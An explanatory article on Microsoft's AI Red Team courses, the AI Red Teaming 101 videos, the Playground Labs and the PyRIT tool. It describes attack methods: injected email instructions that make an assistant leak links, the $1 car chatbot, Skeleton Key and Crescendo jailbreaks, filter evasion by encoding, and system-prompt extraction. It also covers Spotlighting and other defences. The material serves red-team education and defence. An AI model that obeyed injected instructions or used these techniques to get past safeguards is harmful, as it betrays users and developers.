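# Microsoft AI Red Team's public training: AI Red Teaming 101 and the conference courses

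## The team, its courses and who they are for

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user, to find safety and security failures. Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. The team tests the company's AI products before release, and since 2024 it has also taught outsiders to do the same kind of testing. Its first courses were paid two-day classes at security conferences. On July 9, 2025, Microsoft released AI Red Teaming 101, a free series of ten videos.

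Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations, and Roman Lutz, an engineer who builds the tools, described the team's work on the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. Westerhoff's group tests high-risk generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) across the company. It looks for ordinary security holes, and it also tests whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and what the model can do on its own. Microsoft calls dangerous, biased or psychologically damaging output "Responsible AI harms" to distinguish it from security breaches, and the courses use the same term.

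Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* videos aim to teach viewers, among other things, how AI red teaming differs from traditional red teaming. A traditional red team tries to break into an organisation's systems, usually without warning the defenders, partly to see whether they notice. In AI red teaming, the product team knows about the test. The testers play benign users as well as hostile ones, since a chatbot can give harmful advice to somebody who asked in good faith.

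The work on Phi-3, a small language model, shows why secrecy would hinder the team. In its guide to that year's Black Hat conference, Microsoft (2024) described a "break-fix" approach in which the AI Red Team worked closely with the model's developers. Testers found failures, developers fixed them, and the testers tried again. Microsoft said this approach cut harms by 75%, but didn't explain in the guide how it counted them.

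### Terms the courses rely on

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company that builds a product on one usually adds a system prompt, which the courses also call the metaprompt. It contains hidden instructions from the developer, and might tell a shop's chatbot to discuss only the shop's goods. The model processes these instructions, the user's message and any documents it has fetched as a single sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text.

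In direct prompt injection, a user exploits this by typing instructions that override what the developer told the model to do. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, a web page or a database entry, and the model follows them when it reads that material for someone else, who may have asked only for a summary. A jailbreak is an input that targets the model's safety training, getting the model to produce something that training should make it refuse.

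### From conference panel to video series

The teaching goes back to a panel at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event, in 2022, and a hands-on tutorial in 2023. The tutorial covered three kinds of attack that predate chatbots: evasion (altering an input so that a classifier mislabels it), poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries). By the autumn of 2023 attention had moved to generative AI. Siva Kumar (2023) gave a talk at a Stanford seminar, *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming*. According to the seminar announcement, more than 2,500 hackers had gone to DEF CON, the big annual hacker convention, that summer to attack AI systems.

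The first full course was "AI Red Teaming in Practice", at Black Hat USA in Las Vegas. Black Hat's *BHUS24 Training Map* (2024) lists two sessions, on August 3–4 and August 5–6, with Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez of the AI Red Team as trainers. Microsoft's guide has one entry for all four days and names a third trainer, Martin Pouliot.

The team adapted the course from internal programmes for other red teams at Microsoft, according to *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, the page for a later edition on the site of NDC Conferences, a Norwegian organiser of developer events. So its first students were people who already attacked software for a living and needed to learn how models fail. NDC Conferences aimed the public version at security professionals too.

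NDC's page also has the fullest account of what the course involved. Lectures alternated with "playground" sessions, in which students attacked AI applications that the team had built for the course, and with coding labs on PyRIT, the team's open-source software for automating red teaming. Later sessions covered how to fortify the same applications. Students learned how systems such as GPT, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA work, and practised several ways of prompting a language model, including retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. They also examined real vulnerabilities from Microsoft products, which is probably the part of the course that an outside trainer would find hardest to match.

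The course then ran online on November 18–19, 2024, according to a certificate for Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)* (2024). Minnich and Lopez taught it in person again at NDC Security in Oslo, starting on January 20, 2025, for 13,490 Norwegian kroner (roughly $1,200 at the time), according to the listing for NDC Conferences' *AI Red Teaming in Practice*.

The free videos came out in July 2025, a few weeks before the next paid class, and are meant for a much wider audience. Microsoft names security professionals, machine-learning engineers and enterprise architects as the main audience and adds business leaders, who aren't mentioned for any of the paid courses. Viewers can start with any episode, and the slides are free to download. Viewers can also try the Playground Labs, an open-source set of practice challenges taken from the Black Hat course.

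Minnich and Lopez returned to Las Vegas in August 2025 with a course under a new title, "Breaking GenAI: Offensive Security for Modern AI Systems". Black Hat (2025) again scheduled two runs of two days each, on August 2–3 and 4–5.

People who can't travel can take a recorded course, Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*. It sells for $799 under the Black Hat name, in partnership with Tinycode, and Minnich and Lopez are the course leaders. Informa Connect markets it to security professionals, AI engineers, incident responders and security managers. It rates the course as beginner level but requires students to be able to write Python scripts and know the basic concepts of machine learning. The page explains how to claim professional education credits but gives credit counts only for two other courses, on penetration testing and infrastructure hacking.

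| Format | Length | Price | What students need | Teachers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Red Teaming in Practice, Las Vegas, August 2024 | Two days, run twice | – | – | Minnich, Lopez, Pouliot | Black Hat; Microsoft |
| The same, online, November 2024 | Two days, 16 credit hours | – | – | Minnich, Lopez | Black Hat |
| The same, Oslo, January 2025 | Two days | 13,490 NOK | Laptop; OpenAI and Hugging Face accounts with API keys | Minnich, Lopez | NDC Conferences; NDC Conferences |
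| AI Red Teaming 101, July 2025 | Ten episodes | Free | – | – | Microsoft |
| Breaking GenAI, Las Vegas, August 2025 | Two days, run twice | – | – | Minnich, Lopez | Black Hat |
| Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems | Self-paced | $799 | Intermediate Python; basic machine learning | Minnich, Lopez | Informa Connect |

A dash marks a detail that the organiser's page leaves out.

### How the syllabus moved

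The course descriptions are advertising copy. In them, the team says it was the first to combine Responsible AI testing with security testing and that it assessed every high-risk AI system at Microsoft in the past year. The descriptions are more useful as a record of what the trainers thought worth advertising than as evidence for these claims.

In the 2024 text for Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, the course rested on three "pillars": traditional software vulnerabilities in AI systems, vulnerabilities specific to AI, and Responsible AI vulnerabilities. It was meant to teach students to test any machine-learning system for the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a widely used public list of common weaknesses. The tools included Semantic Kernel and LangChain, which are for building applications on language models; NeMo Guardrails, which restricts what such applications do; Counterfit,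 an older Microsoft tool for attacking machine-learning models; and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)* had the same text.

PyRIT is missing from that list, which is odd because Lopez created it. But the list opens with "such as", so the trainers may well have used PyRIT anyway. Microsoft also had a separate PyRIT session at the same conference.

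A revised text for Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, under class number 2108, replaces the tool list and the OWASP target with "manual and automated methods" and the real Microsoft vulnerabilities. NDC's version uses much of the same wording and names PyRIT. It lists AI-specific vulnerabilities, Responsible AI vulnerabilities and mitigations in place of Black Hat's three pillars, leaving out traditional software flaws.

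They don't return as a separate topic in the on-demand course. Its outline runs from AI fundamentals through prompt attacks and multi-turn attacks (those spread over several messages of a conversation) to agents, open-source tools, and content and societal harms. The clearest addition is agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions over a series of steps. An attacker who takes control of an agent can therefore make it act as well as produce text. Informa Connect lists "agent hijacks" among the problems that students learn to find. The named tools are now Garak, PyRIT and LangChain. The first two attack models and score the results, whereas most of the tools listed in 2024 were for building applications or restricting what they could do.

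Both Black Hat texts open with the line that there is "so much more to red teaming AI systems than prompt injection". The outlines suggest that the course has nonetheless shifted over time toward prompt attacks and away from ordinary application security. That may be sensible for students who already know application security, but it suits the engineers and managers in the newer audience less well.

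### Lopez's departure and Black Hat since 2025

Lopez has left Microsoft, although Informa Connect still describes him as a senior researcher there. According to *Gary Lopez*, RSA Conference's speaker page for a March 23, 2026 presentation, he spent four years at the company and is now the founder of Tinycode, the startup behind the on-demand course.

Lopez appears to have taken his conference teaching with him. At Black Hat Europe on December 8–9, 2025, he taught "AI Red Teaming: Attacks on LLMs, Agents, and Multimodal Systems" (multimodal systems handle images or sound as well as text). Black Hat's *BHEU25 Training Map* (2025) lists him without mentioning Microsoft. The same class ran in Singapore on April 21–22, 2026, and Black Hat's *BHA26 One Pager* (2026) names Tiny Code, Inc. as the presenter. None of the other thirteen classes in Singapore carried the AI Red Team's name.

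It is less clear whether the team taught at Black Hat USA in August 2026. In its announcement for the event, Microsoft (2026) promoted a keynote, research briefings, a booth programme and an online "skilling challenge" on its security products, but did not mention an AI Red Team course. The omission isn't conclusive, because the announcement lists no Black Hat training classes at all. It is still some evidence that the team didn't teach, since in 2024 Microsoft put the team's course in the first row of its schedule.

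### Talks, and the question of DEF CON

Members of the team have also given shorter talks, most of them introductions and many built around PyRIT. At Black Hat in August 2024, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda ran a 70-minute session on the tool, and Minnich joined an AI safety panel with speakers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. At BruCON, a Belgian security conference, Bryan (2024) explained the risks of generative AI layer by layer, from the application down to the training data, then demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a Lakera game that tests players' skill at writing prompts. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2025, PyRIT automated several of the course's practice challenges, according to the company's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*.

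The later talks were for different audiences. Jagdagdorj (2025) gave *AI Red Teaming and Automation* at the USENIX Security conference in August, discussing societal risks and arguing that manual testing can't keep pace with the technology. In November, Lutz (2025) gave *Red Teaming AI* to data scientists at PyData Seattle. The 40-minute talk assumed no previous knowledge and allotted ten minutes to safety and red teaming in general, twenty to PyRIT and ten to questions. Lopez spoke at RSA in March 2026 as Tinycode's founder, so his talk doesn't belong with these.

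The records link the team only loosely to DEF CON, which follows Black Hat in Las Vegas each August. The Berkman Klein Center lists DEF CON among the venues for Siva Kumar's work but gives no session or year. *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, a catalogue of the programme by the newsletter tl;dr sec, lists a main-stage talk by Meta's AI red team on testing Llama 3 and a presentation of Garak by Nvidia researchers at the AI Village, the convention's area for AI security. It lists no talk by Microsoft's AI Red Team in either place. AI Village (2024) also scheduled a training workshop alongside its public model-testing event. The hosts of the question-and-answer session on that event came from organisations other than Microsoft, including Dreadnode, Bugcrowd and the AI Safety Institute.

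## What the video series teaches about attacks and defences

The first seven episodes of AI Red Teaming 101 together argue that language models have weaknesses that come from how companies make them, that attackers can exploit these weaknesses in plain language, and that developers can make this harder by marking text they don't trust. Minnich and Lopez present the videos, though Lopez had moved from the AI Red Team to another Microsoft security team by the time they recorded them.

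Episode 1 names three risks that every generative model carries. In a fabrication, the model confidently states something false, such as a citation to an article that doesn't exist. In an alignment gap, the model has learned behaviour that its developers didn't expect or want. The third risk, prompt injection, is the only one that needs an attacker. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, and Scott Hanselman give a different list in a conference session. According to Microsoft's session page, theirs is hallucination (another word for fabrication), indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks. Unlike theirs, the course's list has an obvious place for a model that gives a well-meaning user a biased answer, which suits a team that tests for Responsible AI harms as well as security holes.

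Minnich then explains in episode 2 how developers train a model. In pre-training, which takes months, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, websites and code, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each wrong guess. This gives the model its abilities, but it also absorbs any bias, misinformation and dangerous knowledge in the collection. Developers train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests only afterwards, in post-training. Minnich says refusals can be brittle because developers add them so late. The dangerous material is still in the model, and a small change in wording, tone or context may get past the refusal.

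### One stream of text

Episode 3 explains prompt injection with an imaginary application that summarises email. It works in five steps:

1. The developer writes a system prompt telling the model that it is an email summariser.
2. The user types a request, for example asking what is in the inbox.
3. The application fetches the user's emails.
4. The application joins the system prompt, the request and the emails into one sequence of tokens. (A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.)
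5. The model continues the sequence. The result may be a summary, or it may be a command to another program, such as one that sends mail.

At step 4, the model fails to distinguish sentences that have authority from those that don't. Direct prompt injection enters at step 2, when the user types an order to send the emails to an outside account instead of asking for a summary. Indirect prompt injection enters at step 3. In Lopez's example for episode 4, Alice sends Bob an email containing instructions for Bob's assistant. When Bob asks for a summary, the assistant also collects sensitive links from his other messages and sends them to Alice, without mentioning this in the summary.

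A filter that looks for harmful wording may not stop prompt injection, because the words themselves may be harmless. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is ordinary from the account's owner but an attack in an email from someone else. They also point out that injection can happen by accident, when a model acts on instructions that a document's writer meant for a human reader.

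Older systems had the same flaw. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, where an attacker mixes commands into database entries. Hines and colleagues prefer a comparison to the telephone network, which once carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so hobbyists could imitate the tones and call long distance for free. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a similar separation in language models but see no straightforward way to achieve it with current designs.

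### The one-dollar car

The course's main real-world example of direct injection is a car dealership's chatbot. As Minnich tells it, a dealership in Quebec launched the bot in 2023 to answer customers' questions. A user told it to agree with everything and to call each reply a legally binding offer, then asked for a new SUV for $1. The bot agreed. It had no connection to a payment system, so the dealership lost no money, but screenshots spread widely. Minnich says the dealership had to shut the bot down and publicly distance itself from the bot's replies.

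The dealership was in California. VentureBeat identified it as Chevrolet of Watsonville and the user as Chris Bakke, who got the bot to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of $58,195. Other dealers using the same software had similar incidents, so one may also have happened in Quebec, but the details in the video are from the Watsonville incident.

The press reports also differ from the video on what happened next. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, switched it off for that dealer. A salesperson at the dealership knew only of some strange activity on the website. Fullpath's chief executive said that people had tried for hours to make the bot misbehave and had mostly failed, and Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that it often refused.

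Minnich correctly notes that the attack took no code or special access. But according to the logs, it also took many attempts by many people, so a tester who tried twice might have seen only refusals and passed the bot as safe. Safeguards outside the model protected the dealership. The bot couldn't complete a sale, and WardsAuto reports that staff stopped the deal.

### Attacks in one message

Episode 5 covers attacks that need only one message. Minnich compares many of them to social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving up access. The attacker may claim a role that sounds responsible, plead, flatter, threaten or make the request part of a story. Claiming a role can work because the model can't check who is typing. Emotional pressure and fiction can work because a refusal can depend on how a request sounds, even when the answer would reveal the same thing.

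None of these attacks works reliably. In Minnich's demonstration, a practice bot guards a file of passwords. Plain requests, pleading and direct orders all fail, and so does her first attempt at a story. Claiming a profession works, as does a second, more specific story. She advises testers to work out whether the resistance comes from the model's training or from a filter added later, because the two fail in different ways. She also advises developers never to put anything confidential in a system prompt, because her team can usually extract it.

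Attackers disguise words to get past filters. A block list may stop a particular word, but it won't match that word if the attacker puts spaces between the letters, translates it or encodes it. The model can often still read the result, so as models get better at reading odd text, simple filters will miss more attacks that work.

### Attacks over several messages

In episode 6, Lopez presents two multi-turn attacks that Microsoft published in 2024. In one, Skeleton Key, the user gets the model to amend its safety rules by asking it to add an exception rather than drop them. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that in tests in April and May 2024, the attack worked on seven models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. All seven models are now old, and Microsoft told their developers about the attack before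 publishing it.

GPT-4 was the exception. It resisted when the amendment came in a user's message but gave way when the testers put it in the system message. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4 was successfully treating the two differently. This qualifies the lesson of episode 3, because it shows that training can partly teach a model which text takes priority, though attackers may still find ways around it.

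*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that opens with a general, harmless question and escalates gradually, with each message building on the model's last reply. The paper reports high success rates on every model tested. Lopez says Crescendo is one of the techniques the AI Red Team uses most. It exploits a weakness in how models refuse, since a model can refuse an outright request and still reach the same answer through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

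Bullwinkel, Russinovich and other Microsoft researchers, including Minnich and Siva Kumar, later examined a model's internal processing to see why, in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They used two versions of a small Llama 3 model, one with ordinary safety training and one that also had "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. They had PyRIT run 20 Crescendo attacks for each of ten forbidden objectives. Even against the version with circuit breakers, the software scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful. The developers of circuit breakers had measured an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of attacks, and the researchers found that the automatic scoring did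 not always match their own definition of success. They carried out five attacks by hand for the closer analysis of the model's internal processing.

They then trained a classifier to tell harmful replies from benign ones using only the model's internal activity. It was right more than 99% of the time on single-message examples. Next they gave the model the final, harmful reply of each Crescendo conversation with varying amounts of the conversation that preceded it. The classifier generally labelled less of the reply as harmful when more of the conversation was included. This gives some support to Minnich's remark about brittleness, since the safety training worked on the kind of input it had covered but carried over poorly to another kind.

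One of their side experiments is relevant to the email summariser. The researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so the model's own earlier replies appeared to come from the user. Changing the labels that showed who had written what made almost no difference to the results.

### Spotlighting

Episode 7 covers defence, and nearly all of it is about Spotlighting, Microsoft's family of methods for marking untrusted text. Lopez co-wrote the paper that introduced it (Hines et al., 2024). In each method, the application changes the untrusted document before the model reads it, and the system prompt describes the change and includes an instruction not to obey anything in the document. A developer can add this to an existing product without retraining the model.

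**Delimiting** puts a marker at each end of the document:

`<<The meeting is at noon.>>`

Delimiting only requires the model to follow a simple instruction about the markers. But an attacker who learns the markers can write a closing one into an email, and everything after it will appear to be outside the document. Hines and colleagues include delimiting for comparison and advise against using it. Microsoft (2025) later described a version with randomised markers, which an attacker can't copy in advance.

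**Datamarking** spreads the marker through the whole text, usually in place of the spaces:

`The^meeting^is^at^noon.`

Because every part of the document is marked, there is no longer a single boundary for an attacker to forge. The model has to read text with the marks in it, which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, already did well. The obvious gap is text without spaces. Lopez says he noticed during the research that some languages don't use them, and an attacker can also leave them out.

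Hines and colleagues therefore recommend a more elaborate version, in which the application inserts the marks at random points between tokens and picks a new marker for every request. If the application draws the marker's $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker has a $1/N^k$ chance of guessing it. With a set of 20 characters and a five-character marker, that chance is one in 3.2 million. A leaked system prompt is also of little use to the attacker, because the marker in it has already expired.

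**Encoding** converts the entire document into another alphabet. In base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, the example becomes:

`VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=`

After encoding, no part of the document resembles an ordinary instruction, and missing spaces no longer matter. The defence only suits models capable enough to read encoded text, an ability that attacks using disguised wording also exploit. Lopez says GPT-3.5 sometimes struggled with base64, while GPT-4 and later models read it easily.

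ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, is a poor choice of code because applying it twice restores the original. An attacker can write an instruction in ROT13 and let the application turn it back into plain English. Hines and colleagues explain this weakness and call base64 "one-way" by comparison. That term is loose, since anybody can decode base64, but it is much harder to write ordinary text that base64 encoding turns into a readable instruction. Microsoft's 2025 description still offers ROT13 as an option.

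### What the 2024 test measured

To test the three methods, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to abandon the task and reply with a specific word. They gave these to three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An attack succeeded only if the word replaced the whole answer, so a summary that mentioned the instruction counted as a failed attack. This made the scoring easy to check but kept the attacks very simple.

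Without any defence, about half or more of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded when its task was to summarise. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, and the other two methods did far better:

| Task and model | Attacks that succeeded with datamarking | With encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Summarising, text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | – |
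| Answering questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Answering questions, GPT-4 | 1.0% | – |
| Answering questions, text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | – |

A dash marks a combination for which Hines and colleagues give no figure.

Datamarking did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced it sharply, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the strongest models. But the encoding figures they report come from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that has trouble reading a document will also have trouble following instructions in it, so the near-perfect protection may be partly due to the model failing to understand the text. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how well encoding protects GPT-4, the model the researchers recommend it for.

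Hines and colleagues also say they don't know why Spotlighting works, but they suspect that the marks make the text's origin clearer to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on Google's trials of a version that inserted a marker every eight characters. In those trials, Spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If that holds generally, the method works more by keeping the model from recognising the attack than by helping it recognise untrusted text.

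Lopez ends the episode by saying that Spotlighting can protect against many of the jailbreak techniques from earlier in the series. This works only when the attack arrives inside a document. In Skeleton Key and Crescendo, the attacker is the user, whose messages the model is supposed to follow, so the application has nothing to mark as untrusted. SC Media reported that Microsoft has used a different defence against Crescendo, a filter that examines the pattern of the whole conversation instead of the latest message.

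### Attackers who adapt

The 2024 test used a fixed set of 1,000 documents, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that fixed attacks on Spotlighting and a similar defence succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and that the rate rose above 95% once a search program could keep revising the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer defences, some of which did very well against fixed attacks but let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

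The 95% figure may not apply to every version of Spotlighting. The test seems to have used delimiting, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, and encoding might do better. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which covers seven models working as web agents, the original injections succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 31% for the most resistant model, Sonnet 5, and to 95% for the least resistant.

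A learner who stops at episode 7 therefore has a simple defence that blocks crude, ready-made attacks, and could easily mistake it for a solution. Microsoft was more careful in guidance it published the same month as the videos. There it called Spotlighting "probabilistic", meaning that it lowers the odds of a successful attack without ruling one out, and made it one of several layers. Another is Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for injections before the model acts on them. The layers that give firm guarantees restrict what a hijacked model can do. For example, after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, showed that a hijacked assistant could leak data through an image's web address, Microsoft blocked that route entirely.

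*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports putting some of the protection outside the model. Every defence that relied on the model's judgement eventually failed, the strongest after roughly 250 rounds of attack, while nothing leaked past an output filter in 15,000 attacks. The attacks tried directly to extract hidden information, which is probably easier to spot in a reply than a misdirected email is.

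The equivalent for the email summariser is to give it no power to send mail. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it.

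## How the practice labs and PyRIT work

The Playground Labs let a learner try these attacks on chatbots that the AI Red Team built as practice targets. Six of the twelve challenges are easy, four are medium and two are hard. Microsoft's guide lists the relevant videos for each challenge and, for some, a notebook (a document of runnable code) that solves it with PyRIT.

| Labs | Task | Difficulty | Episodes | PyRIT notebook |
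|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7 | Get a bot to reveal a password file | Easy, medium | 3 | Yes |
| 2, 8 | Get a secret word out of the system prompt | Easy, medium | 5, 9 | No |
| 3, 4, 5 | Lead a model to forbidden text over several messages | Easy | 6, 10 | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Repeat lab 3's task with guardrails on | Medium, hard | 6, 7, 10 | Yes |
| 6, 11, 12 | Plant instructions in a mock web page | Easy, medium, hard | 4 | No |

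Labs 3 to 5 run with safety filters off, and some of the multi-turn labs use dangerous topics such as weapons.

Lab 6 shows how little of a page an attacker needs to control. The learner gets a mock cooking page and a bot that summarises it. In episode 4, Lopez replaces one heading with an instruction, and the bot writes a poem in Spanish instead of summarising the page. He compares this to an attack by someone who can edit only a comment on another person's site.

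All twelve labs are attack exercises. Episode 7 teaches Spotlighting, a defense, but in its matching labs the learner tries to get past guardrails. Unlike the paid course, the labs don't teach how to fortify an application.

### Running the labs at home

To run the labs, a learner needs Python, Docker (software that runs programs in self-contained packages) and an account with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The account must have a chat model, such as GPT-4o, and a model that turns text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. One command then starts a landing page and twelve copies of a chat application, one for each challenge. The labs are free, but Azure charges for using the models. Trainers can write their own challenges by editing one file and running a script.

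The Black Hat version needed much more infrastructure. Microsoft hosted the challenges on Azure, and a load balancer spread the students' messages across several model endpoints so the class wouldn't hit any one endpoint's usage limit. Students found the challenges on CTFd, a platform for hacking contests that tracked their progress and ran a leaderboard. They submitted their conversations through another application, where reviewers scored and commented on them. Some of the original labs also involved AI-generated pictures, which the public set leaves out.

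The public landing page has no leaderboard and doesn't record progress. An organiser can turn CTFd back on for a larger event. The download also includes the code for the reviewers' application, but someone working alone has no reviewers to use it.

In lab 1, software checks the bot's replies and announces when the passwords appear. This is easy to automate because the contents of the file are fixed. Lab 3 needs a person's judgement, and Lopez tells viewers that they can practise the attack but won't get a grade. Microsoft advises anyone just trying the challenges to decide for themselves whether they have succeeded.

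That's easy enough in lab 5, where the aim is to get profanity about inflation. On a technical topic, a reply can look alarming but be too vague or inaccurate to help anybody, and a beginner may not notice. A reviewer could also point out that a student had got less than the task required. Someone learning alone doesn't get that correction, and so gets less practice in judging how serious a failure is.

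### The parts of PyRIT

A person types every attack in the series until Episode 8, which introduces PyRIT. The tool began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for the team's own tests. Microsoft (2024) released it publicly on February 22, 2024, saying that it didn't replace manual probing. PyRIT followed an older Microsoft tool, Counterfit.

In Microsoft's video, Lopez divides PyRIT into six main parts. Datasets include prompts, templates and objectives. A target receives the prompts. It is usually a language model but can also be a storage account where the tester plants a document for a model to read later. Converters rewrite prompts on their way to the target, for example by translating them, encoding them or laying the text over an image. Scorers evaluate the replies, and memory is a database that records everything. The sixth part, which Lopez calls an orchestrator, runs the attack by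 calling the other parts in order.

Microsoft's documentation compares PyRIT's parts to Lego bricks. A tester can point the same attack at a different model, or change the scorer, without rewriting the rest. Converters and scorers can also use models. A single test may use one model to translate the prompt, another to answer it and a third to judge the answer, and an error at any of these steps can make the result unreliable.

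PyRIT also needs memory to continue an attack over several turns. A chat model normally processes only the messages included in each request, so PyRIT has to look up the earlier messages and send them again with each new one.

Templates and converters let a tester work at scale. Suppose a template asks for advice on a subject for a certain kind of person. Ten subjects and ten kinds of person give 10 × 10 = 100 prompts. Using three converters separately adds three altered versions of each prompt, for a total of 400 including the originals. A tester can also stack converters. If each of the three can be on or off, in a fixed order, every prompt has 2³ = 8 versions, for a total of 800.

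All 800 variations still come from one sentence, so they will miss any weakness that needs a different idea. Using a model to score the replies also costs money, because each reply needs at least one more model call.

In his own demonstration, Lopez runs PyRIT against the first level of Gandalf, the password game, and PyRIT extracts the password in one turn.

### One test from start to finish

Nina Chikanov of the AI Red Team demonstrates a complete test in episode 9, using five prompts about illegal activities:

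1. She loads the prompts from a file into memory and chooses a label for the test.
2. She selects a GPT-4o model as the target, a converter that puts spaces between letters, and a scorer that looks for refusals.
3. The orchestrator adds a system prompt, converts each of the five prompts and sends it to the target.
4. The scorer asks a model whether each reply is a refusal. PyRIT reverses the answer, so any reply that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack.
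5. PyRIT stores the verdict with a written reason, and Chikanov uses the label to export the results to a file.

Each exported record contains the original prompt, the converted prompt, the reply and the score. *PyRIT* (2024), the paper on the tool's design, also describes memory as keeping both versions. A reader of the report needs the original prompt to understand the test, and a developer needs the converted prompt, the exact text the model received, to reproduce the failure.

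Chikanov goes through three of the results. The model refused two of the prompts and answered the third with a general explanation of a financial crime and a disclaimer that the crime was illegal. PyRIT counted that answer as a success. One of the refusals was in Japanese, which Chikanov doesn't read, so she relied on the scorer's explanation. These explanations are very useful to a team that tests in many languages, but a tester who doesn't read the language can't check the scorer's verdict.

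The results show little about how GPT-4o behaves for customers. Chikanov used a deployment with "unsafe" in its name, and she used a system prompt to instruct the model to ignore its content rules, neither of which an ordinary user can do.

### One model attacking another

In episode 10, a second model receives an objective and writes an attack prompt, the target replies, and a scorer judges the reply. Microsoft's documentation describes the same loop, which repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. The documentation recommends using an attacking model without safety filters, since a filtered one may refuse to write the attacks.

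Chikanov first runs an attack on a text model, with a limit of three turns. The target refuses each time and the attack fails. Her second run is against DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Filters repeatedly block the request, but PyRIT keeps retrying and the attacking model rewords the request until DALL-E returns an image. PyRIT counts this as a success, but the request that got through was much milder than the earlier ones, so the image may not meet the objective. She also runs an automated version of Crescendo, which reaches its objective in about three turns after the target has refused a direct request.

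Each demonstration is a single run, and a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time, so none of them gives a success rate. The image run does show the value of persistence, since a person might well have stopped after being blocked the first few times.

### When the scorer is wrong

After the financial-crime reply, Chikanov concedes that the scorer sometimes needs adjusting, depending on what the tester considers harmful. Her scorer measured refusal, which is easier to detect than harm, but a model can answer a request without providing anything beyond what an encyclopaedia has.

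The team's earliest scorers only matched text, such as a password in the reply or the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that the team began using models as judges because text matching couldn't handle more complex tests. These judges flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and missed harmful ones that came with disclaimers and polite wording.

Even a fairly accurate scorer can produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of the 400 replies in the earlier example are harmful. The scorer catches 18 of these (90%) and wrongly flags 19 of the other 380 (5%). The tester has 37 flags, of which 19 are false, and two harmful replies have no flag.

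In general, if a share $p$ of replies is harmful, and the scorer flags a share $r$ of the harmful replies and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

The scorer in this example judges 379 of the 400 replies correctly, or 94.75%. A scorer that never flagged anything would judge 95% correctly and would be useless. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when one kind of reply is much more common than the other.

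To measure its scorers, the team spent months collecting several hundred replies and having people grade them. In one set of results, the kind of scorer Chikanov used, with GPT-4o as the judge, matched the human grades 85% of the time. It caught 94% of the successful attacks, and 79% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the unsuccessful attacks, nearly five times the rate in the invented example. At that rate, a run with 20 harmful replies in 400 would produce about 111 flags, about 92 of them false.

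That is probably too pessimistic for most real runs. About half the graded replies were successful attacks, and the rest may include many borderline cases. A run against a well-defended product would contain many plain refusals, which are easier to recognise. Even so, a tester shouldn't report the raw number of flags as the number of failures.

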